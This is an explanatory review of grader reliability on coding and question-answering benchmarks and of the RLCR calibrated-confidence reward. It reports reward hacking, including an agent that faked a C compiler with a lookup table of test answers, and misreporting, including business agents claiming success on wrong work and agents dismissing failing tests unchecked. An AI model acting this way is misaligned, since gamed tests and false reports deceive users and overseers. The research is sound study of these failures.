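Whether flaky tests belong in case B depends on why they fail. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on the task or anything else about the answer. Suppose 5% of verdicts are reversed at random. Patches that are certain to be correct then pass 95% of the time, and patches that are certain to be incorrect pass 5% of the time, so the model learns to report 95% and 5% confidence. More practice will not move these figures to 100% and 0%, but the patches keep the same ranking, and anyone who knows the error rate can correct the numbers. If the tests instead time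 out mostly on slow but correct programs, the error is systematic, and the model will learn to be underconfident about such programs.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of untested inputs. The researchers asked agents to build 30 large programs and let them see tests of each feature separately. A second set of tests, which the agents never saw, used the same features in combination. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the unseen ones. Its code for joining tables and its code for grouping rows each worked alone, but the grouping code could not find columns that a join had added. An agent that learned to judge its databases from the visible tests would have no evidence about queries that combine joins and grouping.

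The choice of training tasks can leave out whole kinds of task, not just a set of inputs. Developers can train on verdicts only where a verifier exists, so a pool of tasks built from software changes with tests contains no tasks involving travel policies or stock orders. The training record therefore doesn't show how often the model succeeds at those tasks.

Case D might arise if people fix easy bugs themselves and give the agent only the hard ones. Suppose 80% of the training bugs were easy and the agent solved 90% of them, but it solved only 30% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 78%. Unless it learned to tell the two kinds apart, it will estimate a 78% chance of success on each hard bug and be 48 points too confident. Good discrimination in training therefore gives some protection when the mix of tasks changes.

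In case E, the model's own methods distort the record. On another SpecBench task, an agent had to build a C compiler (a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run). It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers there. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the unseen ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the unseen ones, but the search program that chose between versions kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. A training algorithm that rewards passes would also favour the lookup table.

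The record can also be misleading when the model's work is correct. In *The Verification Horizon*, 60% of one model's training attempts passed, but the rate was 72% among the 4% in which it retrieved an existing solution, such as the original human fix. The retrieved patches may be good, but a new bug has no published fix to retrieve. Like the manager whose new employees all had mentors, the model would have learned its success rate with help it no longer has.

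Graders that fit case F exactly are rare, since useless output seldom has perfect formatting by accident, but some come close. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task that involved solving partial differential equations. One attempt passed every hidden check after the researchers renamed a single output field and left the numerical logic unchanged. They concluded that the task tests whether an agent can deliver a program that works with a specified interface, not whether it can solve the equations.

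### Criteria for a kind grader

A grader gives kind feedback for self-assessment to the extent that it meets these criteria:

1. It judges many attempts, soon enough for developers to train on the verdicts.
2. It accepts correct work and rejects incorrect work, and any errors that remain are random.
3. Each verdict applies to the particular claim in which the model stated its confidence.
4. It counts as success what the user would count as success.
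5. It covers the kinds of tasks and inputs that the model will meet in use, in similar proportions.
6. It stays accurate as training changes how the model works.

*The Verification Horizon* has a shorter list of criteria for training coding agents in general: a verifier should be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust when a model optimizes against it. The Qwen team thinks most existing methods meet only two of these. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover "only a thin layer of intent", language-model judges are scalable and faithful but open to exploitation, and human experts are faithful and robust but too slow. This list has no counterpart to the third criterion above. A model can improve its work from one verdict on the whole result, but it needs to know which of its claims were wrong to learn which ones to doubt.

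Like the manager's records, a grader can be kind for one purpose and wicked for another. A project's existing tests give almost ideal feedback for learning to judge whether a patch will pass them, but much less reliable feedback for learning to judge whether it solves the user's problem.

### Coding agents in business software

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) looked at what happens when agents trained largely on code have to use it for other kinds of work. They built a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing and staff. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. The agent could write and run its own code, and had login details for the database and basic examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation.

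In one scenario, one customer needed 40 chairs within 7 days and another needed 30 within 10 days, and each had a budget. The agent had to allocate stock, order manufacturing where needed, keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimize procurement costs and leave list prices unchanged. A verifier then compared the database with the correct final state and checked whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest solution, linked the records properly and followed company policy.

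Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the first ten scenarios, which were easy tasks such as choosing the cheapest vendor or creating an invoice. When scenarios involved five or more decisions and constraints, it first produced workable but needlessly expensive plans, then stopped meeting the constraints at all. GPT-5's business plans were as good or better, but it made more mistakes calling Odoo's functions and scored lower overall.

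Many of the failures produced no error message. One agent, told to order only from American vendors, ignored the country field and selected vendors with words like "American" or "Northern" in their names. Another, told to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation, decided that they must be in a fridge. The company had no fridge, so the search returned nothing, and the agent concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. A third split up an employee's holiday although the policy required consecutive days. The agents almost always reported success, whether their solutions were good or bad.

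Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback agents get. Odoo returns an error if the code uses a wrong field name, but accepts an order that breaks company policy. They suggest that training has the same imbalance. Coding agents get dense, clear feedback on whether code runs and tests pass, which teaches them "that execution success equals task success". This would be case C of the six, because the training record contains plenty about code and little or nothing about business decisions, and the agent treats the two as if they matched.

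The study supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. Its agents failed without noticing, in an environment that flagged coding errors and almost nothing else. But that environment alone might explain the false reports, whatever happened in training. A new employee who picked the wrong vendors and saw no error message might also report that the order was done. The holiday case fits this less well, because the agent had the rule in its instructions and could have checked its schedule without Odoo. Even there, the agent may just be bad at checking its own work.

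Ivanov and colleagues did not train any models, ask for numerical confidence, give the same agents ordinary programming tasks for comparison, or report how many claims of success were false. An agent that reports success on everything will look much more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones, even if it has learned nothing special about code.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same business tasks for the same amount of time. One copy would get a reward when its code ran without errors, and the other when the database ended up in the right state. If the first copy then made more false claims of success on new tasks, even where both copies did equally good work, that would be strong evidence that the training feedback was responsible. If both copies made the same number of false claims, the lack of feedback during the work would be the better explanation.

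## How often tests and other graders are wrong

Most research on how often graders are wrong uses SWE-bench. Agents' patches for it are public, and each task comes with a reference patch, the fix that a human programmer wrote and the project accepted. The benchmark's versions include SWE-bench Lite, with 300 of the more self-contained tasks; SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks that software engineers checked for unclear instructions and unsuitable tests; and SWE-Bench Pro, with longer and harder tasks.

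### Incorrect patches that pass

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns how Django starts the command-line program for the PostgreSQL database. Django should supply the password in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so the reference patch first converts the password to text. The test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 agent-written patches pass without the conversion, although they fail if the password is a number such as 12345.

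Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, use this case to illustrate a semantic blind spot, in which tests run the changed code but do not check some behaviour that matters. A tool that lists which lines the tests run can reveal a coverage gap, where no test runs the changed code, but it would not reveal the problem with the password test. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request does not mention numeric passwords, so some programmers might accept these 25 patches. Borderline cases like this are one reason estimates of the error rate differ.

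To find out how many wrong patches pass, Yu and colleagues had a language model write more tests for each task. Tests for the issue came first and exposed wrong patches in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for changed code that no test had run raised this only to 198. The model then wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that still passed, along with tests to catch them, which raised the total to 251. So errors that tests miss in code they do run seem to be a bigger problem than code they never run.

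Two earlier studies checked passing patches in other ways. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran model-written tests on both the agent's patch and the reference patch, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. In one case, the issue asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test used data with the same points missing from both variables. The agent's patch passed that test but raised an error when only one variable had a missing value.

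SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human programmer changed along with the fix, so Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the project's other tests too. They then had a model write tests on which the agent's patch and the reference patch would give different results, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that only 22 were certainly wrong.

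| Study | Passing patches checked | How they were checked | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | 599, on 23 Lite tasks with weak tests | Extra tests and manual review | 28.4% |
| *UTBoost* | 584, on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | Extra tests and manual review | 15.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Those of three agents on Verified | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Those of three agents on Verified | Estimate from the 77 inspected patches | about 11% |
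| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041, from 30 agents on Verified | Extra tests, including ones aimed at plausible errors | 19.8% |

The two *UTBoost* percentages look high because they cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, and leave out the other 277 Lite tasks and 474 Verified tasks. *SWE-ABS* ran the *UTBoost* tests on all 11,041 patches, and the tests rejected 105, or about 1%. Its own tests rejected 2,184 of the same 11,041, so the measured error rate depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers test the patches.

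Added tests can also reject correct code. *SWE-ABS* found on manual inspection that its new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them. If it had dropped those tasks instead, the share of wrong patches would have been 15.2%. In 2023, researchers gave HumanEval, an older set of short programming exercises, about 80 times as many tests, and pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi. But a later study in their survey found that on MBPP, a similar set, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were wrong.

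Between a tenth and a fifth of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were probably wrong. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, is higher. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, and of these 15,000 attempts, 11,041 passed and 3,959 failed. If all the failures were wrong, and so were the 2,184 passing patches that *SWE-ABS* rejected, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong patches, or 36%. If some of the failures were correct, the rate was higher.

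On these figures, an agent with average results would pass 74% of the time and be correct 59% of the time. If training taught it to predict its passes perfectly, its stated confidence would be 15 percentage points too high on average.

Some wrong verdicts come from misread test results, not from the tests themselves. SWE-bench uses a small program to read results from a log. The program sometimes mistook a test's description for its name or misread a result that ran over two lines. After fixing the program, Yu and colleagues found 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly recorded as passing. Their new tests had also caught some of these.

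### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found mostly the opposite error. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that the issue did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so every patch that used another name failed.
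- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One reference patch fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model often failed. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The true share could be larger, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

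OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review by engineers found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the first review and 9.4% according to the engineers.

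That is far fewer than *SWE-ABS* suggests. It exposed weak tests in half of all Verified tasks, and about as often in a sample of 150 Pro tasks. But it counted a task if even one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, while OpenAI's reviewers decided whether the task as a whole was broken.

The two groups also examined different samples. An audit of failures will mostly find correct work that the tests rejected, while a study of passing patches can find only wrong work that the tests accepted. So the results are compatible, and the same test suite can make both errors. For example, it might require a function name that nobody mentioned and still miss the numeric password.

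In a software project, the programmer who writes a fix usually writes its tests too, and those tests only need to show that this particular fix works and keeps working. They can safely depend on a name the programmer chose. The same tests become unreliable when used to grade other solutions to the same problem, which may be correct but use different names.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

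Users may also want more from a patch than correct behaviour. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) review patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models from 2024 and 2025, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that their projects had merged. They did not know which patches an AI had written.

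The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, which their projects had already merged. METR therefore divided the AI merge rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the issue.

Clumsy code can behave correctly, and each agent had one attempt, without the chance to respond to comments that a human contributor normally gets. The tests therefore did not necessarily wrongly accept half of the patches. But many users want a patch they can merge, and a model that learned its confidence from the tests would be much too confident that its patches could be merged.

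METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues. They found wrong rejections in only one issue. With so few cases, the true rate could still be nearly one in five, so this is weak evidence against OpenAI's findings. A patch that fails because of a function name may also have other faults that would stop a maintainer from merging it.

### The agent's own tests

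Since an agent cannot see the hidden tests, much of its evidence about its own work comes from self-tests, the tests it writes or chooses to run. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how good this evidence is for ten recent agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent built 73 software features in a total of 263 successive stages. It continued from its own code at each stage, and nobody told it whether a stage had passed.

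| Situation | Stages that met the hidden tests of new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Last self-test failed | 45.2% |
| Last self-test passed | 52.7% |
| Last self-test passed, and the previous stage had passed | 71.3% |
| Last self-test passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |

A passing self-test raised the chance of success by about two percentage points over the average. Self-test results were just as uninformative for the strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, which passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages after a passing self-test and 68.1% after a failing one.

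In the published totals, the agent's last self-test passed in about 77% of the stages that met the hidden tests and about 70% of those that did not. If self-tests were used as a verifier, so that an agent was confident whenever its last self-test passed and doubtful otherwise, its confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.53, barely above chance.

The previous stage mattered much more than the self-test. In one task, the first stage added a function that starts a job, and the second added one that starts a job and waits for it to finish. An error in the first function can make the second fail too. Agents rarely retested earlier stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, they never noticed the earlier error.

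Agents also tended to dismiss self-tests that failed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It had checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Some of these explanations may well have been right, since 45% of the stages passed the hidden tests anyway.

### How a patch and its test can share a mistake

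An agent that misunderstands a task will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding. The agent that moved Django's cutoff for two-digit years from 70 to 50 might test its patch by checking that 60 becomes 1960. The test would pass, but in 2017 the right answer was 2060. More tests based on the same cutoff would also pass.

A test written by someone who read the task separately would be more useful than one written by the agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent misreads 20% of tasks and makes no other mistakes. If its tests follow its own reading, every patch passes and 20% of the passing patches are wrong. If a second reader writes the tests and also misreads 20% of tasks, independently of the agent, both read the task correctly 64% of the time and both misread it 4% of the time. Even if they always misread those tasks in the same way, 68% of patches pass and only 4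 in 68 of those are wrong, or about 6%.

*FEATUREARC* gives evidence that misreadings of this kind are common. In 239 stages, the hidden tests of new behaviour failed even though the agent's self-tests covered every requirement, the last self-test passed, and the previous stage had no failure. Faulty logic or a misread specification explained 54% of these failures, and missed cases or partial work explained 24%. The agents had usually tested the right feature but expected the wrong result or left out a case.

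Hidden tests could be at fault here, as they often were in SWE-bench. To check, the first author examined 60 of these stages and traced the source of the first failing expectation in each. The expectation was explicit in the specifications in 34 stages, followed from them in 12, and followed from the original code in 14. All 60 expectations therefore had some basis, although this was one person's judgement.

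Stages still passed the hidden tests more often when the self-tests covered all of the requirements (54.9%) than when they covered only some (42.1%). Part of that difference may arise because tasks that are easier for agents to do are also easier for them to test.

### Tests that others wrote, and tests that miss the bug

Running a project's existing tests avoids some of this, because other people wrote them. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and counted a self-test only if the agent ran the project's tests. In one analysis of 414 runs with a passing self-test, 125 of the patches (30%) failed the hidden tests at the time of the first pass.

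The 70% success rate was for single bug fixes, which are easier than the tasks in *FEATUREARC*, where the rate was 53%. It is also weak evidence of what the self-test added. In a larger set of runs by the same agent, about 30% never contained a correct patch, so the agent's overall success rate was also at most about 70%. A project's existing tests usually passed while the bug was still there, so passing them after the patch mainly shows that the patch broke nothing.

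Scripts that the agent wrote itself were worse evidence than the project's tests. Yang and colleagues calculated the effect of submitting a patch at the first passing check instead of continuing to work. The agent would solve up to 3.9 percentage points fewer tasks if only the project's tests counted as checks, and 8.7 points fewer if its own scripts counted too.

Existing tests are not enough to check a fix for a new bug, so many agents write a reproducer, a script meant to trigger the bug. A useful reproducer fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. If it never triggers the bug, it passes on both versions and gives no evidence that the patch works.

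Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, checked the reproducers of two agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, built on the older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reproducers triggered the bug in only 41% to 57% of tasks. Of SWE-agent's patches, 17% to 26% passed the reproducer but failed the hidden tests, compared with 4% to 5% of Agentless's.

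Ceka and colleagues calculated the shares from all patches, and fewer of Agentless's patches passed their reproducers, so the shares do not show that Agentless wrote much better tests. Agentless follows a fixed procedure with a separate step for reproducing the bug, which Ceka and colleagues think made its checks more reliable.

### Answer checkers, judging models and proof checkers

Whether other graders err more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones depends on what they compare. An answer checker that follows fixed rules errs mostly by rejecting correct answers written in a different form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. On mathematics questions, at least 99% of the answers that such checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi collected these figures from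 other studies.

How often a checker is wrong depends on its settings as well as its rules. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. A model trained with the strictest configuration could learn to assign low confidence to correct answers because of their punctuation.

Judging models accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. In one study using MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A judging model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Researchers have also fooled some judging models into approving a response that consisted of a single colon.

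One exception is a reward model in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Yang and colleagues found another when they showed a fresh copy of their agent's model each patch that had passed a self-test and asked whether to submit it. The copy rejected 160 of the 272 patches that passed the hidden tests. So a developer has to measure each judge on the specific question it will answer.

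With proof checkers, the errors come mainly from translating the problem into a formal statement. The audit of Lean benchmarks that found vacuous and unprovable statements reported 4,833 faults, 398 of which were proven mechanically. In another study, a system automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong, even though the proofs may all have been valid.

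### Error rates once training begins

Almost all of these rates come from a fixed collection of outputs, and training changes what the model produces. A false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of mistake. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the wrong outputs and the grader accepts a share $a_i$ of that kind, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \sum_i w_i a_i .$$

The grader determines each $a_i$, but the model determines each $w_i$. The rate can therefore rise sharply even if nobody touches the grader.

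Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 500 are wrong. In 490 of these it makes an ordinary mistake, which the tests always catch. In the other ten it writes the expected outputs directly into the program, which the tests always accept. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that the tests accept, is 2%. If training reduces the ordinary mistakes to 40 and the other ten remain, the rate rises to 20%. If the model also learns that writing in the expected outputs earns a reward, and does it 160 times, the rate rises to 80%.

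The false negative rate can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a judging model that, without an answer key, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. As a model in training begins to solve harder problems, such a judge will reject a larger share of its correct answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge caught also fell, from 68% to 17%, when the answers came from stronger models.

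Deliberately searching for errors also finds more of them. In one surveyed study, a program looked for known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. Training gives a model many more attempts, although the model initially looks for correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi still regard rising error rates during training as a hypothesis for graders that check work against an answer key or tests. The change from 68% to 17% came from comparing different models rather than following one model through training. A study of MBPP that did follow training found no increase over 800 steps in the amount of wrong code that the tests accepted.

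## Rewarding calibrated confidence with the Brier score

In RLCR, Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty to the pass/fail reward, so that the grader's verdicts train a model's stated confidence as well as its work. The method is easiest to follow if we assume for now that every verdict is right.

### How the reward works

In RLCR training, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of where the answer might be wrong, and finally a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The outcome $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is

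$$R = c - (q - c)^2 .$$

A correct answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. The rest of the training is much like ordinary RLVR, with 32 attempts per question.

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the best confidence to state is the true chance of success. For an answer with a 70% chance, the rewards are:

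| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Stating 100% confidence instead of 70% raises the reward by 0.09 when the answer is correct and lowers it by 0.51 when it is wrong. Training doesn't require knowing $p$ in advance. Over many questions, attempts whose confidence is close to the success rate of similar answers get a higher reward on average, and training makes them more likely.

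If a model states its true chance $p$ of being correct as its confidence, its expected reward is $p^2$, which still rises as its answers become more likely to be correct. Raising $p$ from 70% to 80% raises the expected reward from 0.49 to 0.64. Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. They also prove that, among answers with confidence stated this way, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

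The second property depends on the pass/fail part of the reward. With the Brier penalty alone, a calibrated model's expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores as well as a correct answer with 100% confidence, and is much easier to produce. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

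The RLCR reward can also be understood as a weighted average of scores on quizzes with different thresholds $t$. Each quiz gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $t$ is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging such quizzes over different values of $t$ gives a reward that encourages both honest confidence and correct answers. RLCR's reward is the average with weight $2(1-t)$. Under this reward, stating 70% confidence is equivalent to answering every quiz with a threshold below 70% and saying "I don't know" on the rest.

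A model learns much less about its chance of being correct from a reward with a single confidence threshold than from the Brier score. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. This model only had to learn whether its chance of being correct was above 50%. When they later asked it for numerical confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

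### Why the penalty has to be bounded

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is one proper scoring rule, and another is the log score, which charges $-\ln q$ when the answer is correct and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong. If the log score replaces the Brier penalty, the best confidence is still $p$, but an honest model now expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

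If the reward adds a logarithmic score to correctness instead of a Brier score, a model that attempts a question with a 30% chance of success and reports 30% confidence earns −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Under RLCR, which uses the Brier score, the honest attempt at the 30% question earns 0.09 on average, and giving up earns 0.

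A larger bonus for correct answers would help, but no finite bonus removes the problem completely. Suppose a correct answer earns a bonus $\lambda$, and let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for stating confidence $p$ when the answer turns out correct or wrong. Damani and colleagues show that better answers always pay only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The left side is $1-2p$ for the Brier score, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, the left side is $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero and is already 13.8 when $p$ is one in a million.

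A bounded penalty can also be too large relative to the bonus. If developers double the Brier penalty but keep the bonus at 1, a model that honestly reports its chance of success $p$ has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on an artificial task where the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. It can also decline by answering −1 with 0% confidence. The model trained with the log score declined nearly every time. The one trained with RLCR made real predictions, 34.4% of them correct, and had an ECE of 0.02.

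The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The log-score model answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But this test used only questions that came with all the paragraphs needed to answer them, so a model had the least to gain by giving up.

Tan and colleagues looked at harder questions separately. They used several rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

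| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with both the doubled penalty and the log score. On an easier mathematics set, the doubled penalty made little difference. So a developer who tests a badly designed reward only on easy tasks might not notice the fault.

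Developers can use the log score if they scale it down enough. Tan and colleagues divided it by about 5.3, so the model has an incentive to give up only when its answer has roughly a 1% chance or less of being correct. Accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

### Results on questions and mathematics

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. A third of the HotpotQA questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one, and a third with neither, so the model had to learn to recognize when it lacked information.

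They compared RLCR with the untrained model, ordinary RLVR, and several ways of extracting confidence from the RLVR model. The strongest of these was a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that was given the RLVR model's answers and predicted whether they were correct. The last column of the table gives ECE on other kinds of question: trivia, science, common sense, and whichever of mathematics or HotpotQA the model was not trained on.

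| Training data | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | **63.0%** | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR with classifier | **63.0%** | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | **0.69** | **0.03** | **0.21** |
| Mathematics | Untrained model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
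| Mathematics | RLVR | **72.9%** | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR with classifier | **72.9%** | **0.78** | **0.10** | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | **0.10** | **0.25** |

RLCR's accuracy was less than one percentage point below RLVR's. Its ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA, against 0.37 for RLVR, and 0.10 on mathematics, against 0.26. RLVR also lowered ECE on both relative to the untrained model, probably because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed high. On other kinds of questions, where RLVR improved accuracy much less, it made calibration worse.

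The HotpotQA result is more impressive than it looks. Most training questions lacked at least one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, while every test question came with both. A model that had learned only its average success rate in training would have been underconfident on the test, so RLCR's model must have adjusted its confidence to the question.

On mathematics, the separate classifier was as well calibrated as RLCR and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. RLCR matched its AUROC of 0.78 only after Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 analyses of its solutions, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. As a side effect of this training, the model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning on other kinds of question but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. A one-line instruction not to do this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

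Listing reasons for and against an answer reduced overconfidence in Koriat and colleagues' human subjects. Writing an analysis before stating confidence also helped Damani and colleagues' models somewhat, but the reward mattered much more. When the researchers asked the ordinary RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis as the RLCR model, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

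RLCR's weakest result is on tasks unlike its training data. After training on HotpotQA, its ECE on other questions was 0.21. This was about half of RLVR's, but confidence and accuracy still typically differed by 21 percentage points. Averages over several datasets can also hide lucky results. The RLVR model reported 85% to 100% confidence on almost everything, and it looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions only because it happened to get about 90% of them right.

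The size of the improvement also depends on the model. With OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 for RLCR and 0.38 for RLVR. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 0.23 for RLCR and 0.36 for RLVR.

### Giving up at zero confidence

Under RLCR, an answer given with 0% confidence earns 0 whether it is correct or wrong. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that this overlap can make training unstable. They trained three small models as search agents, which answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia over several turns, and tested each on three sets of questions. In eight of the nine comparisons, the model trained with RLCR was less accurate than the same model trained with a reward for correctness alone. On one set, the smallest model's accuracy was 22.3% with RLCR and 43.1% with the correctness reward.

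The theorem is correct, since an honest attempt always has a higher expected reward than giving up. But it describes the best possible behaviour, which a model in training may not reach. If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct and the model states 90%, its expected reward is $0.3^2 - 0.6^2 = -0.27$. An attempt has a negative expected reward whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance. Giving up earns 0, so a model that has not yet learned to state 30% can improve its reward by giving up. Once it stops trying such questions, it can no longer learn from them that an honest attempt would earn 0.09 on average. This resembles the "hot stove" effect in human managers.

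Xuan and colleagues' solution is a margin-separated reward, which gives

$$1 + \beta_1\,[1-(1-q)^2] \ \text{ if correct, and } \ -\beta_2\,q^2 \ \text{ if wrong.}$$

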